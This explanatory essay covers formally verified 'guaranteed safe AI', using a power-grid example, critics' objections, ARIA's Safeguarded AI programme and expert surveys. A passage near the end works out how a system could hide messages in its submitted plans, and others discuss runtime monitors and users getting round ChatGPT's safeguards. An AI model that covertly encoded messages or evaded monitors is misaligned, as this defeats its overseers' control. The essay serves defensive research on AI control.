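Good results in ordinary use cannot show how an AI system will behave in untested situations. Some researchers therefore want to rely less on a system's goals and require a proof for each of its actions. Their proposals combine formal verification with calibrated uncertainty and, in some versions, preference learning.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

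*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier tries to prove that an output meets the specification if the world model is correct, or at least to put an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The paper's 17 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro.

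The AI system can be as opaque as any chatbot, because the verifier can check the system's proposed actions without examining its weights. This avoids the difficulty of proving anything about a large neural network.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance. Their example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This is better evidence for the value of theory than for the value of proof, since bridge engineers still work with estimated loads and safety margins.

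Each part can be more or less rigorous:

| Part | Weak version | Stronger version | Most ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Models of cause and effect that experts have audited | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Everything people might want, in every context |
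| Verifier | Improvised tests | A search that would cover every case if it ran forever | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

### One action on a power grid

Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that electrical grids are a good fit for the approach. Suppose an AI system runs a regional grid and proposes switching off a 100-megawatt gas plant between 5 and 6 p.m. to save money. According to the world model, demand will be between 900 and 960 megawatts, and wind farms will supply between 150 and 250. Other plants will supply 700, and a battery can add up to 100. The specification requires that supply can always meet demand.

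The verifier looks for the worst case. Without the gas plant, supply could be as low as 700 + 150 + 100 = 950 megawatts while demand is as high as 960. The verifier rejects the plan and returns this case as a counterexample. The AI system then proposes running the gas plant at 20 megawatts. The lowest possible supply is now 970, above the highest possible demand of 960, so the proof covers every combination in the ranges.

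Calibration matters here because the proof applies only while wind and demand stay within the ranges. If both do so in 99.9 per cent of hours, a shortage can occur in at most about 9 hours a year; at 99 per cent, the limit is about 88 hours, even though the proof is the same. The grid's operators could use conformal prediction to set the ranges, but its guarantee would fail in a storm unlike anything in their data.

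Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this kind of error. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps stays safe in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If ε is 0.001 an hour, the guaranteed probability of safety is 97.6 per cent for a day but only 0.02 per cent for a year. Guaranteeing 99 per cent for a year would require an ε of about one in a million an hour. Designers can approve plans for short periods and demand a new proof each time, which helps if fresh forecasts make ε smaller.

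Designers cannot always assign reliable probabilities to outcomes. The operators may have decades of wind records but no data on how people will respond to a new electricity tariff. A world model can then list the possible responses without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to check them all. If several models of the grid are plausible, designers can give each a probability and update it with new data, as in the Bayesian harm bound described earlier. Exact calculations of this kind are usually intractable, so Dalrymple and colleagues hope to approximate them with neural networks.

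Learned preferences could improve the specification. Households might accept a small risk of a blackout for lower bills, and they may care who loses power first. The operators could ask people to compare such outcomes, fit a reward model to their choices, and have the verifier prove that a plan's outcomes will score above some threshold. They would also have to ask which outcomes are acceptable, since comparisons alone don't show where to set the threshold.

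Dalrymple and colleagues consider reward learning one possible source of specifications, but think it needs much more work to be reliable. They cite several of the theorems on human choices described earlier. Hidden context could also cause problems for the grid. If most households prefer cheap power with frequent short blackouts, a reward model fitted to pooled choices may rate these blackouts as acceptable, even though they could kill someone on a home ventilator.

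The framework has one protection against over-optimisation. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, such as a threshold, so that it gains nothing by raising its score further. But a system that minimises the resources it uses will still search for the plan that passes with the fewest, and that plan may save them by taking a shortcut that the specification wrongly allows.

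The proof depends on the world model being right, so the system also needs a safeguard while the plan is running. If wind power falls to 140 megawatts, a monitor detects that the world model was wrong and hands control to a simple backup program, which runs the gas plant at full power. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier has to prove only that, over the next few moments, the backup could still return the grid to a safe state, rather than that the AI system's plan is safe for the whole evening. For this grid, that means proving that the battery always holds enough charge to cover a shortfall until the gas plant reaches full power.

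### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro made the stronger claim in 2023 that proof is the only path to safe control of highly capable AI. Omohundro defends this claim in a comment under Ammann's reply, arguing that a complex system without a proof of safety probably has flaws, and that powerful AI systems will find and exploit every one of them. He concludes that any approach that works against such systems must use proof.

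Csmith found bugs in compilers, and Claude's proofs exposed bugs in open-source libraries, which supports the first step. However, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would address this by extending the proofs down to sensors and microprocessors, using models based on physics, and by building hardware that reveals any tampering.

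This argument is about what safety would require, not what people can achieve. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both men, are more cautious. They call guaranteed safe AI one part of a portfolio that also includes testing, and they accept that it may not be the only way to get quantitative guarantees. They also expect partial successes, such as a computer that provably cannot be used without the right credentials, to be useful.

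### Whether a model can be good enough

Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann answers, objects that any guarantee would apply to a simplified model, not to the world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure, but no proof that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor would not disable the computer.

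Ammann replies that a model can be correct without being exact. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" may be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. A model made of such statements includes everything that could happen and some things that could not, so a plan that is safe in the model is also safe in reality. This also answers Dickson's point that a verifier would need extremely detailed data about the current state of the world. The grid's operators don't need to know which households are boiling a kettle, because a range for total demand is enough.

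However, nobody can prove that the ranges are wide enough. The claim that wind power will stay above 150 megawatts is based on past weather. Wider ranges are safer but less useful. If the model allowed for the possibility of no wind, supply could fall to 900 megawatts even with the gas plant at full power, and the verifier would reject every plan. Ammann's example of a good simplification is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulation represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beats most people. This shows that a simple model can work well, but the simplification has no proven limit on its error, so the example doesn't show that such a model can support a guarantee.

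Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because its designers must still convince people that it matches reality. He would rather they listed the threats instead and explained why each is or isn't a danger.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator who doubts the figure of 150 megawatts can challenge it, whereas nobody can find the corresponding assumption in a neural network's weights.

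Their other response is less convincing. They argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But that knowledge might exist only in the system's weights, in a form that people can't audit. A guarantee also has to cover every plan the verifier might approve, whereas an attacker needs to predict the results of just one successful plan.

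A commenter under Ammann's reply, evidently Hatfield-Dodds, dismisses the idea that useful models of this kind are feasible. He approves of monitoring a system while it runs, but says this would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This objection is unfair to the design, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it still is. But it is a reasonable complaint about the name. Another commenter, who works on the approach, also considers "guaranteed" misleading and sees the method as one imperfect layer of protection among several.

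Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a correct proof describes the actual machine, with no hidden faults or back doors. Ammann would use cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware to tie the proof to the machine. FlashProve, described earlier, does something similar for a language model's arithmetic, but it doesn't inspect the circuits that run the model.

### Synthesised DNA

The argument over models is sharpest in biology. Hatfield-Dodds says Tegmark and Omohundro proposed requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He says this would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Researchers still don't know what much of human RNA does, and a proof would also require quantum chemistry.

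Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. That property is much easier to specify, because the machine only has to check each sequence against the list and resist tampering. The board would still have to decide which sequences are safe, so the guarantee is only as good as the board's judgement. A strict list would also stop researchers from making new sequences until the board had approved them.

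The objection does apply to one example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Omohundro co-wrote. In that example, an AI system verifies whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a conservative limit.

Ammann defends a version of this idea. She argues that one could show that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells, without simulating a whole body. A virus would fail the check if any pair of proteins might let it enter a cell. The check would also block some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. It depends on accurate models of how proteins interact, and it covers infection but not toxins. Ammann accepts that the larger defence system she would build around it is beyond current capabilities.

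### Language, people and competition

Ammann agrees that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. It suits well-understood fields where small disturbances don't grow unpredictably. It can work when people are involved if only their combined behaviour matters, as with electricity demand, but not if the outcome depends on what one person does.

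This concession weakens the case for the approach as a general answer to AI risk. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite narrow, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that they are necessary. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together provide broad coverage, and that securing power, water and computer networks would limit the damage a hostile AI system could do. Even then, the AI systems people talk to every day would have no safety guarantee.

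A system that can persuade people could also be dangerous because it could hide messages in the plans it submits. If 1,024 different plans for the grid would pass each hour, the system could send 10 bits an hour by choosing among them. Over a year, that is 87,600 bits, or about 11 kilobytes, enough for several pages of text. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the submitted plan is the only acceptable one. The system could then only submit that plan or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit.

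Because few real tasks have exactly one acceptable answer, Ammann would also allow a choice among a small number of answers. Another commenter asks how anyone could model human psychology well enough to decide what limit is safe, and how much economically valuable work could meet such strict conditions. A reader suggests assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits, but admits that nobody knows the number.

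Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that restricted systems can compete. He expects machine learning to outperform explicit software at the tasks machine learning does best, so some risky systems would remain in use. A system that only answers questions is easy to turn into an agent, because a user can ask it which action to take, feed the answer to a robot, and repeat. Omohundro believes that an AI system that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved. This seems too strong, because most of what people ask chatbots has no formal statement. Omohundro accepts that small models running on phones may soon be capable of harm, and would respond by securing the infrastructure they might attack.

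Some of the disagreement was about timing. Dickson thought AI would help with writing proofs, but much less with models and specifications, which he considers harder. Ammann expected AI assistants to help experts write models and to find gaps by generating surprising counterexamples. Since then, AI has made proofs far easier to produce, while finding the right specification has remained the bottleneck. So far that is closer to Dickson's prediction, although newer AI models are getting better at inferring what a program should do.

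### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million. Dalrymple directed the programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally had three areas: building tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs; training AI systems to use the tools; and applying them to real problems.

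On 28 November 2025, ARIA explained why it had stopped choosing a team for the machine-learning area, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills the programme had planned to develop. He had already told colleagues that ARIA would probably not select any applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

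ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of applications that combine software with physical processes. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of offering advanced AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan assumed that developers might not make the riskiest models openly available, which ARIA says rapid progress has proved false. The first-phase projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes, and is now working with companies to build and test AI systems.

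Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, so she now defends the approach as the head of its largest programme. In her revised plan of May 2026, also called *Safeguarded AI*, she drops one of the programme's original aims, which was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers that verify its actions. She now considers timely international agreement less likely and wants to make society more resilient instead.

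The first applications will be in cybersecurity. A call for proposals that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. Dalrymple favoured demonstrating a formally verified firewall that would protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA's model is an earlier American military programme in which verified software, such as the microkernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter with people on board.

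ARIA stopped the machine-learning work because general models were improving faster than expected, so these changes don't show that the framework failed. But its most distinctive claim still lacks the demonstration that was meant to test it. Verifying a firewall requires a model of a computer and of what an attacker can do, which is far simpler than a model of an economy or a human body. The programme has moved towards work that critics already accepted. Hatfield-Dodds says he is broadly in favour of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for research on the safety of AI itself.

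Calibrated uncertainty and preference learning still have a place in the plan. Ammann wants the programme's modelling language to express both known probabilities and uncertainty without known probabilities. She also wants methods for finding out which risks people will accept and for combining their preferences, even when those preferences are only partly known. An AI system might write much of a proof, so people would concentrate on checking the specification and the assumptions. How much they can delegate depends on how reliable and well aligned that AI system is, which Ammann lists as an open question. The programme therefore needs some progress on alignment before it can deliver its full benefits.

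### What panels of experts think

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which ranked research on AI reliability and security. The team invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written important papers in the field. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated at least one of 105 research areas.

They answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Importance meant agreement that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability meant agreement that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to rank the areas, and these came top:

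| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested, and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
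| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

None of the five is a form of formal verification, calibration or preference learning. Six of the top ten areas concern better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and O'Brien and colleagues found that practical evaluation and monitoring generally ranked above theoretical work. The experts rated eight other areas as highly important but not tractable on this budget. These areas involved security engineering, such as protecting the keys to a model's weights, and understanding how models work internally. One of the eight was drawing out the knowledge stored in a model, which matters for honest reports of confidence.

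The exact order means little with so few raters. If one of the three experts who gave the top area a 5 for importance had given it a 4, the area's product would have fallen to 19.83, putting it third. Choosing the highest of many averages, each based on a few ratings, also favours areas that scored well by chance. Suppose experts gave any area a 5 for importance 40 per cent of the time, whatever its merits. All three raters would then give a 5 in 6.4 per cent of cases, so about seven of 105 areas would get a perfect score by chance.

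A larger sample would not remove every problem. The experts chose which areas to rate based on their expertise, so many of an area's scores probably came from people who work on it. They know it well, but also have a reason to think it important. Different people rated different areas, so a higher score may reflect more generous raters. Almost 90 per cent of those invited didn't take part, and nobody knows how their views differ. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as a rough indication.

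The scores also depend on the questions asked. A budget of $10 million over two years suits a new set of tests better than a programme like ARIA's, which has several times as much money and more time. A low tractability score would therefore not mean that the experts thought a field had no future.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a later collaboration between the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND, drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society. It shortlisted formal verification of security properties for a narrower purpose, which was to provide provable mechanisms that would stop specific dangerous actions, such as an AI system sending data out without permission. Participants ranked it ninth in importance and did not include it among the six areas they considered most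 cost-effective.

The participants set the rankings, but some of the people who ran the study have a financial interest in the recommendations. Irregular sells security assessments and helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another co-author helped found a company that makes monitoring tools for AI agents, and the paper discloses that its recommendation on formal verification could expand the market for such tools. RAND told its peer reviewers about these interests and asked them to check for any influence on the method or conclusions.

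Panels like these can show that some informed people consider a subject worth funding, but not what the field as a whole believes or whether a technique will work. The panelists' reasons can be more useful than their scores. The 2025 survey is also dated, because it closed before coding agents made machine-checked proofs much cheaper. Experts who doubted then that $10 million could achieve much in verification might answer differently now.
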